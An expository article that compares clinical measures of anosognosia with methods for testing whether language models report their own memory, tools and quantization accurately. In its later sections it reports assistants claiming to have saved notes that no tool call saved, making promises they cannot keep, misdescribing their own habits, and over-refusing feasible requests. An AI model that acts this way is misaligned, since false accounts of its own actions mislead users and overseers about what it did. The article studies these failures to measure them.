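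One way to avoid this problem is to ask about individual items. In a feeling-of-knowing test, a patient who cannot recall an answer judges whether they would recognise it, and then tries to pick it out from several options. The score depends on how well these judgements match what the patient then recognises, so someone with a very poor memory can still do well. McGlynn and Schacter report an experiment in which patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia often linked to alcoholism, judged less accurately than controls. Other amnesic patients, who had no sign of frontal-lobe damage, judged normally.

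### How far the measures agree

Tondelli and colleagues (2018) gave all three kinds of measure to 27 people, 12 with Alzheimer's disease and 15 with mild cognitive impairment, a milder condition that can precede dementia. The clinicians' ratings and the patient-informant gap agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the patients in exactly the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated.) The test-based scores agreed less well with the other two:

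| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clinician's rating and patient-informant gap | 0.61 |
| Patient-informant gap and five test-based scores | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Clinician's rating and five test-based scores | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| The five test-based scores with one another | −0.05 to 0.43 |

With so few patients, these figures are imprecise, but Hannesdottir and Morris had found a similar pattern in 92 people with Alzheimer's disease. Clinicians' ratings correlated with the patient-informant gap, and neither correlated with the test-based measure. A further study of 32 patients gave similar results.

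The measures may give different results because they assess different things. Interviews and questionnaires cover patients' settled beliefs about themselves, whereas in a test patients judge something they are about to do or have just done. Cacciamani and colleagues describe evidence that people with Alzheimer's disease may recognise soon after a test that they did badly, yet not update their long-term picture of themselves. Researchers call this picture a "petrified self" because it still reflects the person's abilities before the illness. Such a patient could appear aware on a test and unaware on a questionnaire on the same day.

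Tondelli and colleagues favour a single underlying mechanism. In their brain-scan data, higher scores on each measure went with more shrinkage in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the results for only two of the seven measures remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Even methods of the same kind can agree poorly. *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* (van der Zwaan, Roos and de Bot, 2025) assessed 117 carriers of the gene for this inherited brain disease. Physicians identified 13 people as having anosognosia and neuropsychologists identified 17, but they agreed on only 6. Altogether, clinicians identified 24 people, the gap between self-ratings and informants' ratings identified 5, and the gap between self-ratings and test results identified 6. These add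 up to 35 but include only 30 different people, so at most five met more than one criterion. The cut-offs may explain some of the difference, because the researchers counted a gap only if it was at least 1.96 standard deviations from their sample's average, and a rule like that selects only a few extreme cases from almost any group.

This disagreement helps to explain why estimates of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease range from 20 to 80 per cent. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, 2025) gives that range and attributes it to differences in the methods and in how severe the patients' illness was. Estimates are also higher when researchers include milder forms of unawareness. Some cut-offs are much stricter than others. Partial insight in two areas is enough on the Clinical Insight Rating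 Scale, while a score above 32 on the questionnaire requires an average gap of more than one point per question. Severity probably matters at least as much. Tondelli and colleagues (2024) cite about 10 per cent in mild dementia and up to 80 per cent in severe dementia. A single percentage for Alzheimer's disease means little without the stage of the patients and the cut-off, and researchers have not agreed on which measure is best.

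### Awareness of one deficit without another

A patient can be aware of one deficit and unaware of another. McGlynn and Schacter retell the case of a 76-year-old stroke patient who knew that her memory was poor and that her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was. In a 1986 study by Bisiach and colleagues, 28 of 32 patients who had lost half their field of vision were moderately or severely unaware of it, compared with 12 of 36 patients with severe paralysis. People with Huntington's disease may fail to notice their own involuntary movements while recognising that their thinking has slowed.

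A total score can hide such differences, because a large gap on a few questions is averaged with small gaps on the rest. It can even be near zero if a patient overrates some abilities and underrates others. Some researchers therefore score each area separately. In *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia*, Valera-Bermejo, De Marco and Venneri (2022) gave 53 patients and their informants 15 yes-or-no questions, nine about memory and six about other abilities. The memory and non-memory scores were associated with different patterns of brain connectivity.

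### Unaware or unwilling to admit it

A patient with a paralyzed arm who says "there is nothing wrong with my arm" may not know about the paralysis, or may know and be unable to face it. McGlynn and Schacter call the second possibility defensive denial and reserve "anosognosia" for patients who cannot become aware of the deficit. Both kinds of patient can give the same answers, and none of the scores above distinguishes between them.

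Clinicians may mistake avoidance for unawareness. Van der Zwaan and colleagues suggest this because they found that people who more often dealt with stress by ignoring its source, known as avoidant coping, were more likely to be classed as having anosognosia. In an older study of 100 people with hemiplegia, 28 were wholly or partly unaware of it. Some of these patients also claimed to be at home instead of in hospital, but made remarks that showed they knew where they were. The researchers took this as a sign of denial.

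Denial does not explain everything. Someone avoiding bad news has no obvious reason to accept a paralysed arm but reject a paralysed leg. Another of McGlynn and Schacter's cases complained bitterly about his other problems but did not know that his left side was paralysed. In a study of four patients, stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear temporarily removed the anosognosia in two, which is hard to explain if it was a psychological defence.

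Emotion may still play a part in unawareness that starts with brain damage. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, induced positive and negative emotions in stroke patients. Only negative emotion changed the patients' awareness of their paralysis. Gallingani and colleagues found that dementia patients with anosognosia tend to be less depressed than those without it. This could mean that unawareness protects people from distress, or that depressed people notice or report more of their problems.

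### Denying a paralysis while acting on it

Some patients who deny a paralysis behave as though they know about it. For example, a patient who insists that both arms work might pick up a tray by putting the good hand under its middle instead of reaching for both ends. Psychologists call this implicit awareness, which is knowledge that shows in a person's behavior with little or no conscious awareness of it.

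Besharati and colleagues describe two small studies of implicit awareness in patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2010) found it in six of seven patients, and Moro and colleagues (2011) found it in five of twelve. The proportions are not directly comparable, because one study used a verbal task and the other looked at behaviour, but both found patients whose spoken denials did not fully reflect what they knew. The motor unawareness assessment, a newer set of 40 questions and tasks tested on 131 stroke patients, has separate cut-offs for explicit and implicit awareness.

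Implicit awareness could mean that the patients are in denial, or equally that information about the paralysis reaches the parts of the brain that guide action but not conscious belief.

Behaviour can also match the mistaken belief. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to become oval. Garbarini and colleagues gave this task to three stroke patients who were unaware that their left hand was paralysed. The patients drew oval lines with their right hand, as if the left were drawing circles. They seem to have been trying to move the paralysed hand, which someone who secretly knew about the paralysis would have little reason to do.

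### Watching oneself on video

The way an examiner asks about a deficit can also affect the answer. Some paralyzed patients who say they could tie a knot will concede that the examiner could not do it with the same paralysis. This suggests that patients might judge their own paralysis more accurately if they could see themselves from the outside.

In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues filmed a patient known as LM answering questions about her paralysis, then played her a 90-second clip. Immediately afterwards she said that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of the paralysis a month later. Her results on tests of memory and planning had not changed, but her depression score had risen above the average. The researchers suggest two reasons why the video worked when looking at her arm normally would not. It showed her body as another person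 would see it, and she was not trying to move while she watched, so her intention to move could not mislead her.

LM's stroke was recent, however, and she might have been about to recover her awareness anyway. Besharati tested the method on two more patients in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*. The first, ED, was an 88-year-old woman who began the sessions 15 days after her stroke. Watching videos of herself failing to move her left arm made her more aware of that paralysis but not of the paralysis in her leg, so the researchers filmed the leg separately. On a 10-point questionnaire about her arm, where 10 means complete unawareness, her score fell from 7 in the first week after her stroke to 1 after the videos. Her answers had become more accurate even though her arm had gained almost no strength and her leg none.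 She also became better at noticing things on her left side, which suggests that general recovery may have contributed.

The other patient was a younger man who watched the videos 89 days after his stroke, when spontaneous recovery was less likely. In one session he saw a clip of himself and a clip of another paralysed man who was aware of his condition. *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2015), which describes both cases, reports dramatic and immediate improvements that did not automatically extend to every kind of activity.

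Three patients without a control group cannot show how often the method works. It is also unclear whether patients need to see themselves on video. In a study of 40 people with schizophrenia, insight improved whether they watched a video of themselves or of an actor showing the same symptoms, with no clear difference between the groups. Kim and colleagues' *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found that results varied widely between treatments. The more promising ones included video feedback and exercises in which patients compare what they meant to do with what happened.

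In McGlynn and Schacter's training, an amnesic patient repeatedly predicted how many words and actions he would remember from a list, took the test, and discussed the difference with the researchers. His predictions became more realistic, and he began to acknowledge memory problems when asked about them in general. But when asked about particular situations, especially at work, he usually still did not apply what he had learned.

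## Applying the clinical measures to language models

Each clinical measure has a version for deployed assistants that uses the configuration and logs in place of the relative. The configuration shows which tools and memory store the operator has connected, and the logs show which tool calls ran and what the software saved.

| Clinical measure | Version for a deployed assistant |
|---|---|
| Interview scored by how much prompting the patient needs | Note whether the assistant mentions a limit as soon as a request depends on it, only when asked directly, only after a tool call fails, or never |
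| Questionnaire for patient and informant | Ask the assistant about its affordances, then look up the answers in the configuration and logs |
| Predicted score minus actual score | Ask what the assistant can do, then have it try |
| Behaviour that contradicts a spoken denial | Compare the assistant's self-report with its tool calls |
| Watching oneself on video | Show the assistant its own earlier output and ask again |

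Testing cross-session memory by having the assistant try to use it takes at least two sessions. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for help with meals four sessions later. This test can expose a failure that the configuration would not show, because the software may have stored the allergy but not retrieved it. However, a single failed trial does not prove that the memory store is missing, since the search may have missed that note. It therefore makes sense to use the configuration to decide whether an affordance exists, and repeated trials to find out how reliably it works.

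### Scoring claims and denials

Suppose a tester asks an assistant whether it can remember things from one session to the next, in many sessions with its memory store connected and many with it disconnected. Let H be the share of connected sessions in which the assistant says it can, and F the share of disconnected sessions in which it says it can. F is the rate of false claims, and 1 − H is the rate of false denials. H − F is the sensitivity measure S from earlier.

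Psychologists often go a step further and use signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. It gives two scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that each session gives the model some evidence that it has the affordance, and that the model claims the affordance whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The score d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence in sessions with the affordance and in sessions without it. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies. The model leans towards claiming the affordance when c is negative and towards denying it when c is positive. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*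 (2026) applies the same formulas to a model's decisions about when to act, where F is the rate of acting when it should not.

Suppose the tester runs 100 sessions with memory connected and 100 without, and the model promises to remember in 90 of the first group and 40 of the second. Then H = 0.90 and F = 0.40, so

H − F = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.53

c = −(1.28 − 0.25) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.51

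This model's claims do depend on its setup, but it promises too readily. It made 40 false claims and only 10 false denials. Here is how it compares with three other models:

| Model | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| A more cautious model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Promises in 80% of sessions, whatever the setup | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.84 |
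| Always denies having memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0* | +2.58* |

*After a correction explained below.

A clinical discrepancy score would not show that the first two models tell the setups apart equally well. The equivalent score here is the number of false claims minus false denials, divided by the number of sessions. It is (40 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.15 for the first model and −0.15 for the second, which makes the first model look unaware of its limits and the second unaware of its abilities. A model with 25 errors of each kind would score 0, like a patient with perfect insight, despite being wrong in a quarter of its sessions.

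The two scores call for different repairs. A model with a low d′ needs better information about its deployment or better use of what it has. A model with a high d′ and an extreme c may only need a different threshold, which its instructions might supply. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged whether texts were AI-written, and the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. In 24 of 72 comparisons, c did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. In the 14 comparisons where the answers were far from all-yes or all-no, c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. If affordances work the same way, adding "most users have memory switched on" to a prompt would produce more promises without making them match the setup any better. A value of c measured under one system prompt may therefore not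 hold under another.

H − F is worth reporting alongside d′, because d′ becomes unstable when either share is close to 0 or 1. If a model's false claims fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, d′ rises by 0.76 and H − F by only 0.009. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can tell words they generated from words they were given, warns that some high values of d′ arose only because the models rarely claimed to have generated a word they were given.

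### The model that always denies

A model that always denies having memory is accurate on a plain chat page with no memory store. Its discrepancy score there is 0, the same as that of a patient who fully understands their condition. Once an engineer connects a memory store, every denial is false. Because the model never claims to have memory in either setting, H = 0 and F = 0, so H − F = 0.

Overall accuracy would not reveal this unless the test were balanced. If 80% of the test deployments had no memory, the model would score 80%, while the first model in the table would score 66%. A developer who tests the model only without tools or a memory store will reward denial.

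Calculating d′ for this model requires a small correction, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of claims and 1 to the number of sessions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction. With 100 sessions of each kind, both shares become 0.5 ÷ 101, or about 0.005, which gives d′ = 0 and c = 2.58. The two groups should be the same size. If there were 100 sessions with memory and only 20 without, the correction alone would give this model a d′ of about −0.60, even though it gave the same answer in every session.

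### Can a model tell that its weights have been compressed?

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, took the clinical comparison most literally. They gave models a deficit and tested whether the models could detect it. The deficit was quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. They used several methods to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four open models, which had between 8 and 32 billion weights stored at 16 bits each.

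Each version answered three questions about itself: whether it had an internal modification, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. The researchers worded each question in 240 ways and sampled three answers to each wording. The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit models did. Some 4-bit models answered differently. Qwen3-8B, for example, reported quantization more often, but the results varied widely between quantization methods, and the other models showed no consistent pattern. Izawa and colleagues think the differences came from general damage to the models' performance rather than from awareness of that damage.

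They then tried a version of the video method. Each model first answered an ordinary question, and its answer stayed in the context when it was asked about its weights. This did not consistently help. A paralysed patient can see on video that an arm is not moving, but a further test suggests that the models' text contains almost no sign of the deficit. The researchers fed text from the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions into the 16-bit model and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which version had written it. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

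When all three versions read identical prompts, a probe of their internal activity could identify the version with nearly 100% accuracy immediately after the first quantized layer, and with more than 80% accuracy in the final layers. The models contained information about which version they were, but did not use it in their answers.

Izawa and colleagues tried two kinds of training to close this gap. In the first, the 16-bit model learned to recognise quantization from text:

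| Task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the precision behind one text | 33% | about 38% |
| Pick which of two texts came from a given version | 50% | about 61% |
| Pick which of three texts came from a given version | 33% | about 60% |

Most of the improvement was in spotting 4-bit text when other texts were there for comparison. Training hardly helped when there was only one text to look at.

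The other kind of training relied on internal activity. The researchers trained a single LoRA, a small set of added weights, and attached it to all three versions of a model. The versions received identical prompts, so they could get the right answer only from their internal activity. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and later reached 100%, even on wordings of the question not used in training. As a control, the researchers gave different labels to three identical 16-bit copies of a model and repeated the training, and accuracy stayed at chance.

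This looks like acquired self-knowledge, but of a very narrow kind. When the researchers attached the LoRA to models quantized by other methods, the 8-bit versions always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when they kept the original method and changed only the number of weights that share a scale. Training on two methods together did not solve the problem. The models had learned to match particular internal patterns to particular labels.

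The answers to the other two questions show why a tester needs both H and F. After training, the 8-bit and 4-bit models were much more likely to say that they were modified or quantized. The unmodified 16-bit models also said so more often, so at least part of the change was a shift in c. The rise in H alone would have suggested greater awareness.

Two things limit what the models' initial failure shows. For three of the four models, 8-bit quantization changed the average score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general test, by no more than 0.2 points, so they had barely any deficit to notice. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which might have helped them. The experiment is still a useful guide to affordances, because it shows that a model can contain information that doesn't reach its self-reports. However, a missing memory store need not leave any trace inside the model,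 so this kind of training would have no signal to use unless the context differed.

### A companion checked against its logs

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and run on Slack for about a month with nine colleagues in Japan. Lita could start conversations and had three long-lived stores: facts about each user, observations about their habits, and a first-person account of how Lita was changing.

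In the last two stores, the software was supposed to compare each new entry with the old ones, merge any that matched, and raise its confidence in the result. But no two entries could match, because the test split each entry into words at the spaces and required three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words, so each one counted as a single word.

| Store | Entries written | Entries kept | Did merging run? |
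|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about users | 253 | 253 | Not needed; the facts were saved and retrieved normally |
| Observations about users' habits | 402 | 106 | No |
| Lita's account of itself | 184 | 50 | No |

Confidence stayed at its starting value of 0.3 for every entry in the two faulty stores. When a store filled up, the software was meant to delete the entries with the lowest confidence, but because all the values were equal, it deleted the oldest. Lita kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to it most, compared with 10 of 15 about the person who talked to it least. Lita kept chatting fluently throughout. Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered the fault only in the audit, four months after they had prepared the questionnaire.

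For that questionnaire, Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted a short self-portrait and seven statements from Lita's account of itself, and Ikeda revised them. The nine users rated how well the statements matched the Lita they knew, and also answered questions about its memory. Setting these ratings against the records gives a comparison like the one between patient, relative and test:

| Claim | Users' rating | What the records show | Outcome |
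|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72% of the scale | Sound-related words in 18% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Lita remembered past conversations | 67% of the scale | All 253 facts kept, 39 of them retrieved more than once | Supported |
| Lita understood my interests | 50% of the scale | 74% of observations discarded, none ever strengthened | The intended process never ran; other routes unresolved |
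| Lita feels itself changing through conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | No entries ever merged | The intended process never ran; other routes unresolved |

The users reported well on what they could observe, such as Lita's fondness for sounds, but they could not easily judge its memory as a whole. A user notices when a companion recalls something from last week, and may notice when it forgets, but does not see hundreds of observations disappear. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users who saw one kind of memory working credited Lita with another kind that was not working. This is plausible but untested. The questionnaire was anonymous, so the researchers could not link anyone's ratings to that person's logs, and most of the nine users chatted for less than five minutes at a time.

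The audit also shows that a tester should not rely on a system's specification. A grader who read only Lita's specification would have marked "I build up a picture of you over time" as true. The process had never run, but a grader could learn that only from the code and the logs.

### What models report about their habits

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared self-reports with behaviour across many more models. In *AGENTHABIT*, they describe 23 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it asks questions first, searches the web or admits mistakes. They ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and had another model label the behaviour of those 18. They also asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each aspect ten times, shuffling the options, and told them to describe what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant would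 do.

The answer a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits on average. Random choices would have matched on 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 34.8%. Some of the gaps were large:

| Habit | Share of self-reports | Share of observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Openly admits a mistake when correcting it | 96% | 23% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after the first answer | 91% | 16% |
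| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Does no web searches | 78% | 48% |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently | 68% | 27% |

The first three rows suggest that models describe a good assistant rather than themselves, but the last row does not fit this explanation, since nobody wants an assistant that applies requirements inconsistently. The row on web searches is the closest to an affordance. Models had a search tool during the tasks, but the system prompt for the questionnaire did not mention one, which may be why so many said they did not search.

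A stricter comparison uses the whole range of a model's behaviour. By this measure the self-reports did worse than random answers, with an average similarity to real behaviour of 0.48, compared with 0.58 for random answers. This is partly because a model that asks questions in 60% of tasks may reasonably answer "I ask questions" all ten times, which makes its answers much more uniform than its behaviour, so it is fairer to compare the self-reports with the model's most common behaviour.

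Earlier research had mostly given models personality tests written for humans. Contreras (2026) addresses a possible objection to this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five traits.

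The models described themselves very consistently, but their descriptions had little relation to their behaviour. Across the five traits, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Human raters and AI judges agreed fairly well (0.51), so the ratings were not meaningless. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, which people rated more reliably than the other four traits, yet their ratings correlated with self-reports at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, and people rated it as far more guarded. The correlation was higher for verbosity (0.40), but self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). These figures are imprecise because there were only 25 models, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the average correlation is only 0.18.

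One result suggests that the choice of informant matters. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who used another AI model to check these self-reports would have concluded that they were fairly accurate. Contreras acknowledges that the statistical evidence for the difference is weak, but developers can avoid the risk for affordances by checking self-reports against the configuration and logs.

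### Comparing the model with an outside observer

Even an accurate self-report may not show any special knowledge of oneself. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people explained what had influenced their own answers. Observers who had only general ideas about what influences people guessed much the same influences. Both groups were largely wrong, and the people explaining their own answers seemed to rely on the same general ideas as the observers.

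Song, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison by checking each model's self-report against the behaviour of the 13 other models. On average, a self-report matched its own model's most common behaviour on 50.9% of habits and the other models' on 48.7%. Seven self-reports matched their own model better, six matched the other models better, and one matched both equally well. Most of what the self-reports got right was therefore true of assistants in general, as Blandfort and Pawar also found.

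Claude Opus 5 may be an exception. Its report matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of habits but other models' behaviour on only 31.8%, so a description of a typical assistant cannot explain its score. But the gap is fewer than six of the 23 habits, and among 14 models, one or two may stand out by chance.

Measurements taken inside a model can also reflect how hard an item is for models in general. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether various signals could predict which items a model would fail to name. A probe trained on the model's internal activity did better than chance, but five other models' average failure rate on the same item was a better predictor. The probe might therefore have been detecting which items were hard for all the models.

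For affordances, the natural observer is a second model that reads the same context and answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Equal scores are not a concern here, because both models have the same information about the deployment. A higher score for the observer would suggest that the assistant fails to apply that information to itself. For example, the context might describe a tool for saving notes, and the observer might correctly say that the assistant can keep notes while the assistant says that it has no memory. This resembles the patients who realise that an examiner with their paralysis could not tie a knot but insist that they themselves could. If both models are wrong, the problem is probably in the context.

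### Where the analogy fails

Anosognosia follows an injury or illness, and patients may still picture themselves as they were before it. A model with no memory store has usually lost nothing. Izawa and colleagues argue that damage disrupts a self-monitoring system in patients, whereas language models probably never developed one. Quantized models do have an earlier, undamaged state, but the 16-bit models could not reliably report their own precision either. A test of models therefore cannot use the unmodified version as a healthy control, the way a clinician would use someone who has not had a stroke.

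Models' answers also depend heavily on how the tester asks. In a questionnaire by Contreras, which measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). The way an examiner puts a question can affect a patient too, but seldom this much. Some differences between models are also just differences in style. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the number of times a model reported having an answer on the tip of its tongue ranged from 4 to 1,468 across models, while a count based on behaviour varied only about fourfold. A single reply is therefore weak evidence about a model, even if it would be reasonable evidence about a patient, so a tester should ask about each affordance in many different ways and report how much the answers vary.

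In other respects, models are much easier to test than patients. A clinician cannot temporarily restore movement to a paralysed arm to see whether the patient's answers change. Clinicians can usually test a patient only while the ability is impaired, so they can measure the patient's false claims but not F and H together. An engineer can connect and disconnect a model's memory store hundreds of times while keeping everything else the same. The engineer also knows the right answer in every session, without relying on a relative who may be exhausted or anxious.

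The logs show with certainty what the software did, but some self-reports make claims beyond that. For example, the logs prove that Lita's software never merged two entries. To estimate what a working version would have done, Ikeda and Ishikawa had to decide which of Lita's notes about itself repeated earlier ones. An AI judge called about a quarter of the entries redundant. When two people judged 100 pairs of notes using the same instructions, they agreed on 58, almost exactly what chance would produce.

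## Promises to remember and false denials of memory

An operator can often tell that a chatbot's promise is false as soon as the chatbot makes it. For example, "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" is false if nothing in the product can start the model then. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Empty Commitments* to measure how often models make promises they cannot keep, including promises to remember. Researchers have paid much less attention to the opposite error, in which an assistant with a memory store denies having any memory.

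### What makes a promise empty

An empty commitment is a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the deployed system can carry it out. A turn is everything the assistant does between the user's message and the end of its reply, including tool calls. "Let me check that", followed by a search, is not an empty commitment, because the search happens within the turn. Tang and colleagues also exclude promises such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", since the model will run again when the user writes.

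A promise can fail in three ways:

- Capability: nothing in the system can do what the assistant promised, as when a chatbot without a memory store writes "I'll remember that next time".
- Temporal: the assistant would have to act when it is not running, and it has no scheduler. "I'll remind you tomorrow" fails in this way on a plain chat page.
- Agentive: another person would have to act, and the assistant has no way to ask them. An example is "A colleague will call you back".

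Tang and colleagues also count two related errors as failures. In a false action claim, the assistant says it has done something, such as "I've saved that", when no tool call did it. In an unanchored promise, the assistant makes a promise it could keep but does not make the necessary tool call. The same sentence can therefore fail for different reasons. "I'll remember your allergy" is an empty commitment if there is no memory store, and an unanchored promise if the assistant has a tool for saving notes but does not call it.

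### Five setups and 293 requests

Tang and colleagues gave models the same requests in five setups. One had no tools. Another had basic tools, such as a clock, a calculator and a document search, which do not help an assistant remember anything or act later. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory store, or a ticket system for passing work to human staff.

All 293 requests were for something that would outlast the conversation. Tang and colleagues looked for real examples in two public collections of chatbot conversations, but none passed their review. They used 114 commands to voice assistants, 26 customer-support requests and 153 requests from hand-written templates. The templates supplied almost all the requests about memory.

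Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. The system prompt described either a generic assistant or a customer-support agent, and in half of the conditions it also stated what the assistant could and could not do after the turn. There were 20 conditions and 23,440 replies in total. The results below come from the conditions without that statement and, unless noted, from the generic assistant.

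To label the replies, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol first listed the promises in each one without seeing the setup, so that knowing about the tools could not affect what it counted as a promise. Fixed rules then compared nearly all of the promises with the setup. GPT-6.1 Sol also answered five yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it claimed an action that no tool call had performed. Software combined the results into one label per reply. Besides the three kinds of failure, the labels included deferral and over-refusal. Deferral meant that the reply declined something the setup could not do or told the user how to do it themselves. Over-refusal meant that the reply declined something the setup could do.

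Between them, two people labelled 300 of the replies without seeing the automatic labels, and both labelled 100 of these. On the shared replies, their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic labels agreed with theirs less well, at 0.70. The automatic process caught 92% of the failures that the people found, but they judged only 69% of the replies it flagged to be failures. It typically mistook a deferral or a clarifying question for an empty commitment.

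### How often the promises failed

When the models had no tools, 45.9% of their replies failed, with 37.2% making empty commitments and 8.7% making false action claims. Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral 3 had the highest, at 59.7%. Across all models, 41.2% of replies were deferrals, which are a better answer. Tang and colleagues estimate that the overall failure rate is at least 31.5% after removing expected false alarms, without adding anything for failures that the process missed.

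Requests about memory produced by far the most failures. These figures cover both the generic assistant and the support agent:

| What the user asked for | Requests | Failed with no tools | Failed with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember something for a later session | 50 | 82% | 62% |
| Deliver something later | 50 | 47% | 4% |
| Set a reminder or follow up | 93 | 28% | 3% |
| Have a person call back | 50 | 24% | 14% |
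| Watch for an event and report it | 50 | 19% | 6% |

If false alarms are as common for memory requests as for other requests, the 82% figure falls to about 56%. Tang and colleagues suggest that "I'll remember" is the natural way to comply with a memory request. When a user asks for a reminder, by contrast, the models usually reply that they cannot set one. A scheduler nearly eliminated failures on the requests it could serve, but it reduced failures much less on memory requests because it cannot store facts such as a user's allergy.

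In the setup with no tools, the models had no direct information about memory. Some real products save notes in the background without giving the model a tool, so a promise to remember could come true in those products. But a model that cannot tell whether its product does this should make its reply conditional.

The models' promises also changed with parts of the setup that should have made no difference. Adding the basic tools reduced Llama's failure rate from 50.2% to 19.5% but raised Gemma's from 38.2% to 47.4%, although a clock and a calculator do not enable a model to remember an allergy or send a message the next day.

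GPT-6.1 Sol, which Tang and colleagues also tested, did far better. With no tools, it failed on only 4.4% of requests (13 of 293), and 81.6% of its replies were deferrals. Even if all 13 failures came from the 50 memory requests, it would have failed on only about a quarter of them. The comparison is rough because GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies and ran with some reasoning, which was switched off for the smaller models. Still, these differences don't easily explain such a large gap. False promises to remember seem to be mainly a problem for small models, which many companies use because they are cheap to run.

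### When the assistant has a memory tool

A memory store makes a promise to remember possible to keep, but the model may still have to call a tool to save the note. The results for the four open-weight models in each setup show how often that step went wrong:

| Setup | All failures | False action claims | Unanchored promises | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 8.7% | – | – |
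| Basic tools | 32.8% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Basic tools and scheduler | 14.8% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| Basic tools and memory | 28.8% | 10.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Basic tools and tickets | 23.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The first two percentage columns are shares of all replies. The unanchored column is a share of the promises that the system could keep with a tool call, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details. The last column is a share of replies to requests that the setup could serve.

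False action claims were most common in the setup with a memory tool, at 10.4%, compared with 2.0% in the setup with a scheduler. Part of this gap arises because the scheduler could serve about two-thirds of the requests and the memory store only about a sixth. Comparing the memory setup with the basic tools is fairer because the two differ only in the memory store. With the memory store added, false claims rose from 1.7% to 10.9% for Qwen3.5 and from 1.4% to 13.0% for Ministral 3, but fell for the other two models.

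Tang and colleagues argue that models make the false claim instead of calling the tool. Llama saved a note in 62.8% of its replies and made false claims in 2.0%. The other three models saved notes in fewer than 20% of replies and made false claims in 10.9% to 15.7%. The tool's description probably contributed to the increase in false claims from Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3. The model can see from the description that this assistant can save things, so "I've saved that" becomes a plausible reply even when the model hasn't called the tool.

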